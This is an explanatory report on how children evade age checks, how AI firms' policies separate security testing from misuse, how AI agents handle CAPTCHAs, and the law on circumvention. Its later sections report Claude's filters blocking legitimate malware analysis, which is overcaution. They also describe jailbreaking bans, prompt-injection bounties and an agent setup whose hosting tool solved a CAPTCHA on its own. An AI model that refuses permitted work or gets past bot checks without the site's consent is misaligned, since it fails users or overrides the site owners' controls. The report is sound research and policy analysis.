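A service with neither safeguard should therefore probably add a challenge age first, at least if many of its underage visitors are 16 or 17. Liveness detection matters more for younger children, who rarely pass without spoofing. On the same assumptions, a 14-year-old's chance of doing so is 9% with a threshold of 18 and about 0.01% with a challenge age of 25, so nearly all the 14-year-olds who got past a challenge age of 25 would have spoofed the check.

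Liveness detection may do little against a disguise, because the face in front of the camera is real. In a focus group for Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a report on British families' experience of the new rules, one mother said her 12-year-old son had passed as 15 with a simple disguise. A challenge age gives good protection against disguises. If a disguise adds three years to a 17-year-old's estimated age, the chance of passing rises from 37% to 75% when the threshold is 18, but only to about 5% when it is 25.

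The companies that sell age checks argue that such stories reflect badly installed systems. Their trade body, the Age Verification Providers Association, says in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that credible liveness detection should defeat both disguises and animated characters, and that a system that fails to do so wouldn't pass certification. The association had also told Ofcom that spoofs typically succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened the safeguards.

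The association's claim is plausible for pictures and animated characters. Two of the four dating services in Ofcom's sample had no liveness detection, so some set-ups were clearly weak. The claim is less convincing for disguises, since a disguised child is still a live person. The association also has an interest in blaming its customers' settings instead of its members' products, and it gives no success rates for attacks on well-configured systems. Independent tests with adaptive attackers, like those researchers have run on CAPTCHAs and AI safeguards, would be better evidence than anecdotes from either side.

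Unlimited retries weaken any of these set-ups. Some children told Internet Matters that a service had correctly judged them too young but did little to stop them trying again. With three independent attempts, a 17-year-old's chance of passing a check with the threshold set at 18 would rise from 37% to about 75%. The true rise is probably smaller because, as with CAPTCHAs, the attempts aren't independent. But a child can change the lighting, the angle or the spoof between attempts, so services still have good reason to limit retries.

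### Why do the British surveys disagree?

Internet Matters found that 32% of children had got round an age restriction within two months, while Ofcom found that 5% had done so within a year. Both results can be right because the surveys asked about different things.

| | Internet Matters | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 1,270, aged 9 to 16 | Aged 13 to 17, within a larger survey |
| Fieldwork | September to October 2025 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
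| Period asked about | Two months | 12 months |
| What counted | Any age limit, including a typed date of birth | Checks such as a credit card, photo ID or face scan |
| Method | Online | Online and face to face |
| Had got round one | 32% | 5% |

The most common method in the Internet Matters survey was giving a false date of birth, which 13% of children had done. 9% had used someone else's login and 8% someone else's device, and children could give more than one answer. The Age Verification Providers Association points out that a false date of birth isn't a failure of age assurance technology, because a site that asks only for a date of birth isn't using any. The 39% in the BMG Research survey also included such sites.

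These definitions explain most, but not all, of the difference. In the Internet Matters survey, 6% of children had used someone else's ID and 3% had used a random photo on a face check. Depending on how many had done both, 6% to 9% had done at least one of these within two months, which is more than Ofcom's 5% within a year. The children's ages make the remaining difference slightly harder to explain, because Internet Matters surveyed younger children, and the younger children in its sample reported less evasion.

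Memory may explain some of the remaining gap. Internet Matters acknowledges that children may have been recalling events from before the new rules began, when checks were often weaker. Ofcom warns that its own figure may be too low because children may have been less willing to admit to breaking rules in its survey, which included face-to-face interviews. In the Internet Matters survey, a parent answered before the child, which may also have discouraged honesty. So 5% is probably a low estimate for strict checks, and the 32% figure is weak evidence about them.

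The surveys can also be compared by counting only children who had met a face check. Internet Matters found that 53% of children had recently been asked for their age and that 37% of those had used facial recognition of age, or about 20% of all children. If the 3% who used a random photo all belonged to this group, they made up about 15% of it. A similar calculation from the BMG survey gives about 5% for altered images or disguises. Both figures rest on few children, and neither shows how many attempts failed. They suggest that the 5% in the spoofing example is a reasonable order of magnitude, though it could be too low.

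Many children get past age checks with an adult's help. In the Internet Matters survey, 17% of parents had helped their child past an age check and another 9% had allowed it. Some had judged a particular game or livestream to be safe. An adult who takes the selfie will pass both the challenge age and liveness detection, so the best a service can do is check again later. Ofcom found that many services check each user only once, and it suggests repeating the check after signs such as a new login or suspicious behaviour. This would catch some borrowed accounts, but it would also mean more checks for honest adults.

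### How many children use VPNs or go elsewhere?

VPN use in Britain rose sharply when the stricter rules took effect on July 25, 2025. Ofcom's latest estimate is 2.2 million daily users of VPN apps, up from 1.2 million before that date. The data don't include users' ages or reasons, so they can't be used to work out how many of the extra million were children.

Surveys suggest that most children who use VPNs do so for reasons other than getting around age checks. In March 2026, 25% of children aged 11 to 17 told Ofcom that they had used one in the previous six months. Only 5% of all those surveyed had done so to reach material meant for older people or age-restricted features. Internet Matters put the comparable figure at 7% within two months. Its focus groups included children who used VPNs to watch sports that British channels didn't show.

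Visiting a site without an age check is an even simpler way to avoid one. Ofcom's best evidence comes from software that recorded which websites 701 children aged 8 to 14 visited, each for 28 days, between October 2025 and March 2026. This method doesn't depend on children admitting what they did, although it can't show what they saw on the screen.

About 8% of the children visited a pornography service. Half of those went only to services with age checks, and 65% of visits lasted less than ten seconds. The other half, 4% of all the children, visited services where pornography was available without a check, and together they found 121 such services. One 14-year-old boy spent 25 minutes in a single session moving between a search engine and 15 pornography services, and ended on one that had no check.

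The checks seem to have had some effect where they existed. Five children in the study visited pornography services both before and after the rules changed. Their visits to Pornhub, which introduced checks in July 2025, fell from 122 to eight. Five children are far too few to measure the size of the effect, and four of them visited more services in the second period. Some may have been looking for a site they could access.

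Traffic figures also suggest that users moved to sites without age checks. Of 17 pornography services that never introduced checks, ten gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. Visitor numbers fell sharply at services that introduced checks in July 2025, but the lost visitors can't all have moved to unchecked sites, because estimated visits to some 21,000 adult sites fell by about a third overall. Some adults stopped visiting or visited fewer sites, and others probably used VPNs that the traffic data didn't detect.

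The strength of any one site's age check may matter less to a 14-year-old looking for pornography than how easy it is to find a site without one. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography services in Britain had age checks and another ten blocked British visitors, leaving 26 that did neither. In May, a third of the first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors. Google and Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom to make such sites harder to find.

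### What has Ofcom done about weak or missing checks?

Ofcom has fined seven companies a total of about £4.4 million over 24 sites. One of the largest fines was £1 million, against the pornography company AVS Group. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*, the case shows that age checks must be highly effective and not easy to circumvent.

Ofcom's investigations have had a wider effect than the fines alone. It has opened 23, covering 88 adult services, and 73% of those services have since introduced checks or blocked British users. Ofcom gives priority to sites that are gaining users because they have no checks, which makes sense given where children went in its study. But there are many small sites, and those with less traffic are much less likely to have checks. Fear of losing visitors gives them a reason not to add checks, particularly if they depend on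 advertising.

### Can the same methods work at 16?

The UK government plans to bar under-16s from certain social media services from spring 2027. In October 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, published *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* to establish which checks could support the ban. It named four methods: facial age estimation, photo-ID matching, digital identity services and checks based on banking information. Stanciuc reported in *UK social media ban* (2026) that many adults will also have to prove their age.

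Ofcom names four methods for checking that someone is at least 16, compared with the seven methods for 18, partly because younger people leave fewer records. A credit card, for example, shows that its holder is at least 18, so a 16-year-old can't use one to prove their age. The VPN review site VPNLab's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026) reports that photo ID is central to all four, either as the check itself or as the fallback.

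A fallback matters so much here because a challenge age that stops nearly all 15-year-olds would also stop most 16-year-olds. With the same 3-year error, 37% of 15-year-olds would pass a threshold of 16. A challenge age of 23, which gives the same seven-year margin as 25 does for a threshold of 18, would cut this to 0.4%. But it would also stop about 99% of 16-year-olds and 98% of 17-year-olds, so almost all of them would have to prove their age another way. A challenge age of 20 would still stop 91% of 16-year-olds, while letting through about 5% of 15-year-olds.

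VPNLab reports that 94% of UK residents aged 16 and over have a passport or driving licence, which they could use to prove their age, but that about 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither. Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* says that 16- and 17-year-olds without valid photo ID will probably have to take action to get on social media. Unless they can get an ID easily and cheaply, a check strict enough to keep out 15-year-olds will also keep out some 16-year-olds whom the law allows in.

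## Where do AI companies draw the line between testing and misuse?

Anthropic draws the line mainly at permission. People may use its Claude models to attack a system they own or one whose owner has agreed. OpenAI and Google have vaguer rules and reserve the right to make exceptions. None of the three promises to let outside researchers test a system whose owner objects, even if the public would benefit from the results.

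These rules affect research on CAPTCHAs, content filters and age checks because researchers now build some of their tools with AI models, as Sivakorn and Gottlieb did with their reCAPTCHA software. An AI company can close a researcher's account for breaking its rules even if the researcher has broken no law.

### What do the policies forbid?

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans bypassing security controls without authorisation in its section on computer security, one of three places where it deals with evasion. The same section exempts legal research, testing and tool development if users own or operate the system, have its owner's authorisation, or keep within the scope of a bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure policy. A bug bounty pays people who report flaws, and a disclosure policy explains how to look for and report them.

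A separate section, on fraud and abuse, bans getting round "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services" and has no exemption for research. A third section bars users from jailbreaking Claude, or otherwise bypassing its guardrails, without Anthropic's prior authorisation.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban breaching other people's systems, "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing OpenAI's safeguards. They don't define safety testing, so the phrase could refer to tests of OpenAI's own models or of anyone's system. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners case by case.

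Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies the same rule to Google's services and everyone else's. It bans content that helps people circumvent "abuse protections or safety filters", which seems to cover a CAPTCHA solver as well as a jailbreak. Google may make exceptions for scientific or educational reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. As written, this is the widest of the three exceptions, since it doesn't depend on the owner's consent. But the policy doesn't explain how to request an exception, and researchers can't count on getting one.

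| Policy | Other people's security controls | Other platforms' safeguards | The company's own filters | Room for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans bypassing them without authorisation | Bans circumventing them | Bans bypassing them without prior authorisation | Exempts authorised security testing, but not in the fraud section |
| OpenAI | Bans breaching others' systems | No separate rule | Bans circumventing them | Case-by-case exceptions for specific partners |
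| Google | Bans abuse of services and interference with them | Bans helping people circumvent them | Bans circumventing them | Possible exceptions for science, education or public benefit |

Companies also attach rules to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a collection of medical models, bans interfering with services and any attempt to circumvent the models' safety filters. Taken literally, the second ban could prohibit a hospital from testing the filters by attacking a copy of a model on its own computers.

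Google would probably never find out, because a downloaded model can run without a Google account. In 2024, Klyman pointed out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that hardly anyone has the job of enforcing such licences. He thought clear terms could still discourage misuse, since most users aren't trying to do harm. But careful researchers are among the people most likely to obey, so a ban without a research exemption may stop them while barely slowing people who sell CAPTCHA solvers.

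### What does Anthropic's wording leave unclear?

Suppose a researcher wants Claude's help to test whether software can pass reCAPTCHA on a shop's login page, and the shop has agreed. The shop's permission is probably enough under the security section. But a CAPTCHA is also one of the shop's guardrails, and the research exemption begins "This section does not prohibit", so read literally, it doesn't apply to the ban in the fraud section.

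Testing a shop's guardrails at the shop's request probably doesn't count as circumventing them. But the policy refers to "the system owner" as if every system had only one, and here Google supplies the shop's CAPTCHA. If Google's terms forbid automated solving, a researcher with the shop's permission may still be circumventing Google's terms.

It is also unclear when circumvention begins. The fraud section bans "actions or behaviors", which suggests that it covers running a solver against a live service but not writing one and testing it on saved images. But the security section explicitly mentions tools, so a researcher can't assume that writing the code is always acceptable.

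Anthropic could remove much of this doubt by stating in the fraud section, as it does in the surveillance section, that it doesn't prohibit "authorized security research". The omission may be deliberate, since people could easily abuse an exemption in a section about scams and fake IDs. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications of existing rules, but its summary doesn't settle this point.

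Another rule could affect researchers who never touch a live site. Anthropic bans using Claude's outputs to train an AI model without prior authorisation. A researcher would therefore need permission to train a small solver on 1,000 puzzles that Claude had labelled, or a hate-speech filter on test posts that Claude had written. OpenAI's ban covers only models intended as alternatives to its own models or services. It probably doesn't cover the puzzle solver, but it may cover the filter, because OpenAI runs its own moderation service.

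### How would the policies treat five requests?

The table applies the policies to five requests that a model might receive. The last column is an interpretation of the policies' wording, and a company might decide differently.

| Request | Whose system? | Has the owner agreed? | Scale | Who gets the result? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A solver for one's own site | The requester's, though a vendor may supply the puzzle | Yes | One site | The site's owner | Mostly allowed |
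| A benchmark of public puzzles | Nobody's live system | Not needed for testing, but perhaps for collecting | A fixed set of images | Any reader | Mostly allowed |
| An audit of a platform that hasn't agreed | The platform's | No | Perhaps 50 accounts | The public | Anthropic bans it, OpenAI probably does, and Google might make an exception |
| A spoofing test for an age-check vendor | The vendor's | Yes | A planned set of trials | The vendor | Mostly allowed, but not with fake IDs |
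| A solver sold to anyone | Strangers' | No | Unlimited | Any buyer | Banned |

The first request counts as testing if the person owns the site and the solver runs only there. A program that passes reCAPTCHA on one login page would probably work on thousands of others, since Ousat and colleagues found major CAPTCHA services on more than 35,000 home pages. People can also lie about owning a site, and a model often can't check. Limiting the program to one web address would help, though someone with some skill who bought or stole the program could remove the limit.

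Whether building a CAPTCHA benchmark is acceptable depends largely on how the researcher gets the puzzles. Testing a model on saved images doesn't bypass anyone's security, and OpenAI explicitly allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", subject to its other rules. Saving a few hundred puzzles by hand from demonstration pages is unlikely to trouble anyone, but using a program to collect 50,000 from live sites may breach those sites' terms before testing begins. It also matters what the researcher publishes with the images, especially if that includes a trained solver.

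The hardest case is an audit in which a researcher wants to open 50 accounts to find out what a social network shows to 14-year-olds, and the sign-up page has a CAPTCHA. Anthropic's exemption doesn't apply because the network hasn't agreed, and the researcher would probably be breaking the network's terms. OpenAI could call the audit unsolicited safety testing. Google might allow it because it is small and its results have public value, but neither factor counts under Anthropic's wording.

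The main weakness of a rule based on permission is that a platform with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. But the rule is practical, because an AI company can check a letter from a system's owner more easily than a claim to be acting in the public interest, which a spammer could also make. Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by using methods that don't require getting past a check, such as asking real users to share what they see or sending test posts to a moderation service through its ordinary interface.

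In the spoofing test, the vendor's permission covers its own software but not a dating site that uses it, so the tester should work on a test system or get the site's agreement as well. Showing the camera a volunteer's photograph seems to fall within the exemption for authorised testing in Anthropic's policy. But the policy's fraud section bans creating fake IDs and has no exemption, so Claude's help with a forged passport would break the policy even though the vendor had asked for the test. OpenAI bans using people's likenesses without their consent in ways that could confuse others about what is authentic, so the people in the photographs need to agree.

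A CAPTCHA solver sold to anyone fails the tests of permission, scale and recipients. Anthropic's policy bans automated tools designed to compromise many systems without authorisation. Its new section on deceptive campaigns also bans building or selling tools for creating fake accounts in bulk. Anthropic added that section after it caught governments' media and propaganda arms, and private companies, using Claude to run fake news sites and large numbers of fake accounts.

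Some buyers of CAPTCHA solvers are blind and need them, as a seller might argue, but the seller couldn't tell which buyers those are. None of the three policies has a specific exception for accessibility, so even a solver built into a screen reader for one blind user might break Anthropic's rule on other platforms' guardrails. Google's exception for public benefit might cover that solver.

### What do AI agents do when they meet a CAPTCHA?

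AI companies also have to decide what their own agents should do when a website checks whether they are human. OpenAI trained Operator, a browser agent it released in January 2025, to hand CAPTCHAs to the user. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent also asked for confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email, and it paused on some sensitive sites if the user stopped watching. On 607 test tasks, it asked for confirmation an average of 92% of the time when it should have. Those tasks show that an agent won't always follow a rule it learned in training, though they weren't about CAPTCHAs.

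Claude does much the same when it controls a Chrome browser. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool Claude Code, Claude pauses at a login page or CAPTCHA and asks the user to handle it.

Google leaves more to the developers who build agents with its models. Its guide for them, *Computer use*, lists seven built-in safety categories, such as payments and creating accounts, but none of them mentions CAPTCHAs. The guide offers a sample instruction that developers can add, which forbids the model to solve CAPTCHAs "even if you are capable". But the sample also tells the model to ask for the user's confirmation. It isn't clear whether the model may solve the CAPTCHA once the user agrees, and the user's agreement wouldn't mean that the website had consented.

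Handing a CAPTCHA over to a person doesn't always work. In *Grok Bot agent computer blocked by Cloudflare/hCaptcha on Suno; Create often silent-fails*, a post on a forum for the coding tool Cursor, Ekius complained that anti-bot checks were stopping an agent from using a music site. Support replied that the user was meant to take over, but warned that a strict site might keep flagging the agent's cloud browser even after a person had solved the puzzle. Support suggested running the task from the user's own signed-in browser instead.

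Having a person solve the CAPTCHA before an agent carries on does little for a website that wants no bots at all. But it preserves part of the CAPTCHA's purpose, because a ticket reseller, for example, can't personally solve puzzles for 500 agents in the first minute of a sale. Since the strongest models can now solve most ordinary puzzles themselves, this protection increasingly depends on companies' decisions rather than technical limits.

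Whether an AI agent gets past a CAPTCHA also depends on the other software involved. On October 7, 2025, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model, and the software developer Willison (2025) tried a demonstration hosted by another company, Browserbase. The model appeared to open Google's search page and solve Google's own CAPTCHA. Willison wrote a post about this, then learned that Browserbase had CAPTCHA solving built in. A longer video showed Browserbase's tool solving the puzzle while Gemini was still determining whether to do so. Willison retracted the post and deleted several social media posts about it.

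A careful observer had blamed the wrong company, and a website's owner would have even less information. A rule for the model alone also isn't enough, because the agent would still have got through if Gemini had refused to attempt the CAPTCHA. Anthropic's policy addresses this by making users responsible for what their agents do through browsers and connected systems. So a developer who ran Claude on a hosting service that solves CAPTCHAs automatically could break the rules without knowing the service had that feature.

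### How can a researcher get permission?

Verified-access programmes let people who have proved who they are use models with looser filters. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels:

- Defense Access is for work such as analysing malware and confirming reported flaws. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers. They need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
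- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks and the development of offensive tools. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. The target is two weeks, but reviews have been taking longer.
- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications in collaboration with the US government.

Building a CAPTCHA solver seems closer to offensive tool development than to defence, so if Claude's security filters blocked it, an independent researcher might have no access level to apply for. A university counts as an organisation, but the evidence requirements for Red Team Access are designed for in-house security teams, testing firms and governments. A laboratory that studies other people's CAPTCHAs doesn't clearly fit any of these. A firm that tests age checks for clients would need further approval, because the basic programme covers only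 an organisation's own systems and independent bug-bounty work.

Approval loosens Claude's security filters, but the usage policy still applies, so a tester needs the system owner's permission and may not jailbreak Claude. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

These programmes exist partly because the filters also block legitimate requests. On the site AppSec Santa (2026), a security writer describes asking Claude to help analyse a worm (a self-spreading malicious program) that targeted Claude Code. The filter blocked the request and pointed the writer to the verification programme. Anthropic warns that the filters may block permitted work even for approved users while it refines them.

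OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* describes a similar scheme, with an invitation-only programme for people who need more permissive models. Members must still follow the usage policies, and one stated aim is to prevent unauthorised testing. According to AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman criticised Anthropic for restricting access to its Mythos model. In April 2026, OpenAI then restricted its own security tool, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to applicants who submitted their credentials and explained their plans.

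Bug bounties permit attacks on the company's own systems. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public programme that rewards people for reporting ways to misuse its products (OpenAI, 2026). It covers getting past OpenAI's controls against automation and evading its account bans, so a researcher can earn money for beating OpenAI's own bot checks, but not other companies' CAPTCHAs.

OpenAI's programme excludes jailbreaks, which matter most to people who study content filters. OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, and researchers can apply to join them. The programme does cover prompt injections that hijack a user's agent and work at least half the time. This threshold keeps OpenAI from investigating flukes, but an attack that works 10% of the time could still do a lot of damage if someone tried it on a million users. OpenAI's disclosure policy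 explains how to request authorisation to test for ordinary security flaws.

### Should companies decide who may test them?

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a more general solution, a safe harbour for people who evaluate AI models in good faith. Companies would promise that researchers who followed agreed rules would not face legal action or account suspension for their research. The proposal drew on a finding, reported by Klyman, that none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for researchers. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour.

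Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have added more ways to ask for permission, but their general policies still contain no such promise. Anthropic requires prior authorisation for jailbreaking, and OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing. A researcher who tests a model without permission and finds an embarrassing weakness may lose access to the model, and then be unable to check whether the company has fixed the weakness.

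Critics object that this lets companies choose their own testers. A company could favour testers who are friendly or discreet, or limit them to questions it is happy to have answered. The policies don't show that this happens, but outsiders would find it hard to detect. OpenAI's exceptions apply to particular partners, and Klyman warns that privately negotiated contracts can mislead the public about how people may use a model.

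The companies' main reply is that the same access would help attackers. In a cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues for giving defensive tools to more "trusted actors" across society, and it presents its access scheme as a way to make defenders' work easier while preventing misuse. Companies have good reason to check who gets help attacking other people's systems, because if they gave a powerful hacking model to anyone who claimed to be a researcher, strangers would bear most of the risk.

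An AI company can reasonably want to know who is looking for instructions for a weapon, since an impostor could pose as a researcher. That risk is a weaker reason for controlling who may test whether a model wrongly blocks reclaimed slurs or writes insults when asked. Such tests are much less dangerous, and the company deciding who may run them has an obvious interest in the results. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers instead, which would keep some protection against impostors without giving the company a veto over its critics.

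## What does the law forbid, and what testing does it protect?

An AI company that objects to a researcher's test can close their account, but a court can award damages for each evasion or, in a criminal case, send someone to prison. The main American and British laws on evasion target people who get past a technical barrier without permission or supply tools for doing so. None bans publishing a classifier's failure rate, although a researcher may break one of these laws while collecting the data.

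Most legal protection for testing depends on the owner's consent, as it does under Anthropic's policy. A researcher who tests a live service against its owner's wishes is partly protected by the US Justice Department's charging policy and by one unusually generous exception for ticket sites, but could still be sued under a different law.

### What does section 1201 ban?

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, when film studios feared that people would crack the protection on DVDs and share perfect copies. Section 1201 bans circumventing technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work. It separately bans supplying tools or services for this purpose. It also bans supplying tools for defeating copy controls, which limit what people can do with a work once they have access to it.

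Someone can break the ban on supplying tools without using one. The ban covers a tool if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. Where a CAPTCHA is an access control, a commercial solving service would be at risk under all three tests. A web browser that happens to get past some bot checks would probably fall outside the ban, because people mostly use browsers for other things.

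The law applies to a measure that "effectively" controls access, meaning one that normally requires some information or process, applied with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can reach the work. The measure doesn't have to be strong. In 2000 a federal court in New York rejected the argument that DVD encryption was too weak to count. So a CAPTCHA that the leading AI models usually pass could still qualify.

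A successful plaintiff can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. This range makes more sense for a cracked DVD than for a program that sends millions of requests a day. SerpApi, which Google sued under section 1201, calculated that even the minimum would come to $7.06 trillion, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). That implies about 35 billion acts by a company with about 42 staff and a few million dollars in revenue.

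Criminal penalties apply only to people who break section 1201 wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. An academic who gives away a solver therefore has more reason to fear a lawsuit than a prosecution.

### Why did Google's claims fail while most of Reddit's survived?

Google introduced SearchGuard in January 2025 to keep bots away from its search results. The system sends each unfamiliar browser a small program, which an ordinary browser runs without the user noticing. Google alleged that SerpApi, which sells the contents of Google's results pages to other companies, disguised its automated searches as human ones. It also alleged that SerpApi solved a challenge once and then shared the resulting pass with machines that had not. The disguise is evasion in the strict sense, while sharing the pass is more like letting a teenager use an account that an adult has verified.

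Google presented its lawsuit against SerpApi as a defence of other people's work. Its general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), wrote in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* that SerpApi had got round measures protecting "others' copyrighted content". This became the weak point of the case, because Google then had to show that the copyright holders had agreed to the protection.

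On July 20, 2026, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court for Northern California dismissed the claims. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes two grounds. Many results pages contain no copyrighted work, so SearchGuard can't control access to one, and the judge permanently dismissed that part of the case. Other pages include licensed pictures in an information box that Google calls a Knowledge Panel. SearchGuard might protect a copyrighted work there, but Google alleged no facts showing that the pictures' owners had authorised it.

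Google amended its complaint in August and named four sources of permission: a contract with Reddit, contracts with two partners it didn't identify, and its own privacy policy. In a motion to dismiss the amended complaint, SerpApi (2026) objected that Google hadn't shown the court the contracts' wording. A promise to prevent "unauthorized access", for example, might only mean keeping hackers out of Google's internal servers. The complaint's examples of protected content were photographs of two baseball players, and SerpApi pointed out that one photograph dated from 1921 and was in the public domain.

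On November 9 Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four sources and dismissed the amended claims too. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, notes that the judge did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful. The case would end permanently unless Google amended its complaint again by November 30.

In New York, Reddit had meanwhile sued SerpApi and Perplexity, an AI search company that used SerpApi's service. Reddit's posts appear as snippets in Google's results, so the case also depended on SearchGuard. At the end of July, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the circumvention claims go ahead (MLex, *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI*, 2026).

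| Question | Google's case (California) | Reddit's case (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company sue over works it doesn't own? | Yes | Yes |
| Can disguising a bot as a person be circumvention? | Yes | Yes |
| Does SearchGuard control access to a copyrighted work? | Not on pages that contain none | Plausibly, because some snippets are creative enough for copyright |
| Did the copyright owners authorise it? | Google hadn't alleged enough to show this | Reddit had |
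| What happened to the claims? | The judge dismissed them, part of them for good | Most of the circumvention claims go ahead |

Although the two judges reached different outcomes, both accepted that getting past a bot check can be circumvention, which matters most to anyone who builds CAPTCHA solvers. According to Novaknown, the techniques that the California court accepted as circumvention included CAPTCHA solving, giving false browser details and changing network addresses. Another federal judge in New York had held in December 2025 that ignoring a robots.txt file, in which a site asks bots to stay away, is not circumvention. The law therefore treats a request to stay away differently from a barrier, even a weak one.

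SerpApi argued in the Reddit case that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that anyone with a browser can read. Engelmayer disagreed. According to *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the ruling, the judge compared SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock that opens a house to its residents but not to other visitors. The comparison is slightly generous to Google, because its search page is open to anyone who isn't a bot. But a barrier can control access by one group while letting another through, as an age check does.

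The judges differed mainly over how much a plaintiff must say about the owners' permission. Engelmayer held that owners need only have authorised access controls in general, not SearchGuard itself. Pixel Envy's *SerpApi's Motion to Dismiss Reddit Lawsuit Fails* quotes an Ars Technica report that Engelmayer thought it impractical to rewrite licensing deals whenever a company introduces new security. Engelmayer saw no conflict with the July ruling in California because Google had alleged only that it had licences, while Reddit had described restrictions in its contract with Google.

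That explanation became less convincing in November, when Gonzalez Rogers considered the Reddit contract as well and found that it didn't show the owners' authority. The difference may come from how Google pleaded its case. SerpApi complained that Google had quoted Reddit's description of the contract from the New York case instead of producing or paraphrasing the contract itself. Reddit could also rely on its user agreement, which matters because users own the copyright in most posts, so permission has to pass from them to Reddit and then to Google.

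Both cases were at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Neither court had decided whether SerpApi broke the law, and neither ruling binds other courts.

### What do these rulings mean for someone who tests CAPTCHAs?

Section 1201 is a copyright law, so a tester's risk under it depends on what the CAPTCHA controls access to. Running a solver on saved puzzle images gives no access to anything else. Running it on a live forum could be circumvention if the posts are copyrighted and the copyright owners have authorised the CAPTCHA. Using the same solver on the same CAPTCHA could therefore be lawful on one page and unlawful on another that shows a licensed photograph.

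In 2007 a federal court in California found that Ticketmaster was likely to win a section 1201 claim against RMG Technologies, whose software got past the site's CAPTCHA and bought tickets automatically. Bots are a greater risk to ticket sites than copyright infringement, but the court treated Ticketmaster's web pages as copyrighted works.

Customers of a solving service may be liable as well as its owner. Judge Engelmayer held that Reddit had a plausible claim against Perplexity for using circumvention technology, because Perplexity set the terms of the searches and ran them itself. The claim against SerpApi for supplying the technology also survived. But Loeb & Loeb report that he dismissed a claim under the ban on tools for defeating copy controls, because SearchGuard controls access to material, not what people do with it afterwards.

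American appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention is illegal when it has no connection to copyright infringement, so a tester who copies nothing may have a defence in some courts. The appeals court covering California, where many technology companies have their headquarters, has held that circumvention can be illegal without such a connection. Engelmayer left the question open because Reddit had alleged one.

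Section 1201 fits content filters and age checks less well. A filter that screens posts controls what people can say on a platform, not whether they can reach someone else's work, so fooling it would rarely count as circumvention. An age check in front of a library of films looks much more like an access control, at least on Engelmayer's reasoning. That possibility did not come up in either case, and a film company would have little to gain from suing a 15-year-old who got past the check.

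### When is a tool illegal?

Legislators have tried several ways to ban criminal tools without also banning the ones that testers use.

The US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 mostly avoids the dual-use problem by banning conduct. It prohibits circumventing a control that a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits or keep its ordering rules fair. It also prohibits anyone who took part in the circumvention, or should have known about it, from selling the resulting tickets. A typical violation would be using a reseller's program to pass a CAPTCHA and buy several hundred tickets, whether or not the order page contains a copyrighted work.

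The act explicitly exempts research. People may create or use software to find flaws in a ticket seller's controls if they do so to advance knowledge of computer security or help develop a security product. The exemption doesn't require the seller's consent, which makes it more permissive than Anthropic's usage policy. A researcher who relied on it could still face a claim under section 1201 or for breaking the website's terms.

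The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, and state attorneys general enforce the BOTS Act; private companies can't sue under it. The FTC brought its first cases only in 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. The judgments came to more than $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only about $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. Unlike the BOTS Act, Britain's 2018 ticket rules make it an offence to use software to buy more tickets than the seller allows only if the buyer intends someone to profit financially.

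Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make or supply a program intending it to be used for a computer crime, such as gaining unauthorised access. It is also an offence to supply a program "believing that it is likely" to be used in that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Parliament added no exception for researchers, so a tester's main defence is that they had neither the intent nor the belief.

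This test gives researchers an awkward incentive not to warn about misuse. When Teoh and colleagues released Halligan, they warned that others could misuse it. That is good practice, but a prosecutor could cite the warning as evidence of what they believed. The answer should be that believing misuse is possible is different from believing it is likely. A researcher who kept supplying a program after seeing it circulate on a spammers' forum would have more trouble making that argument.

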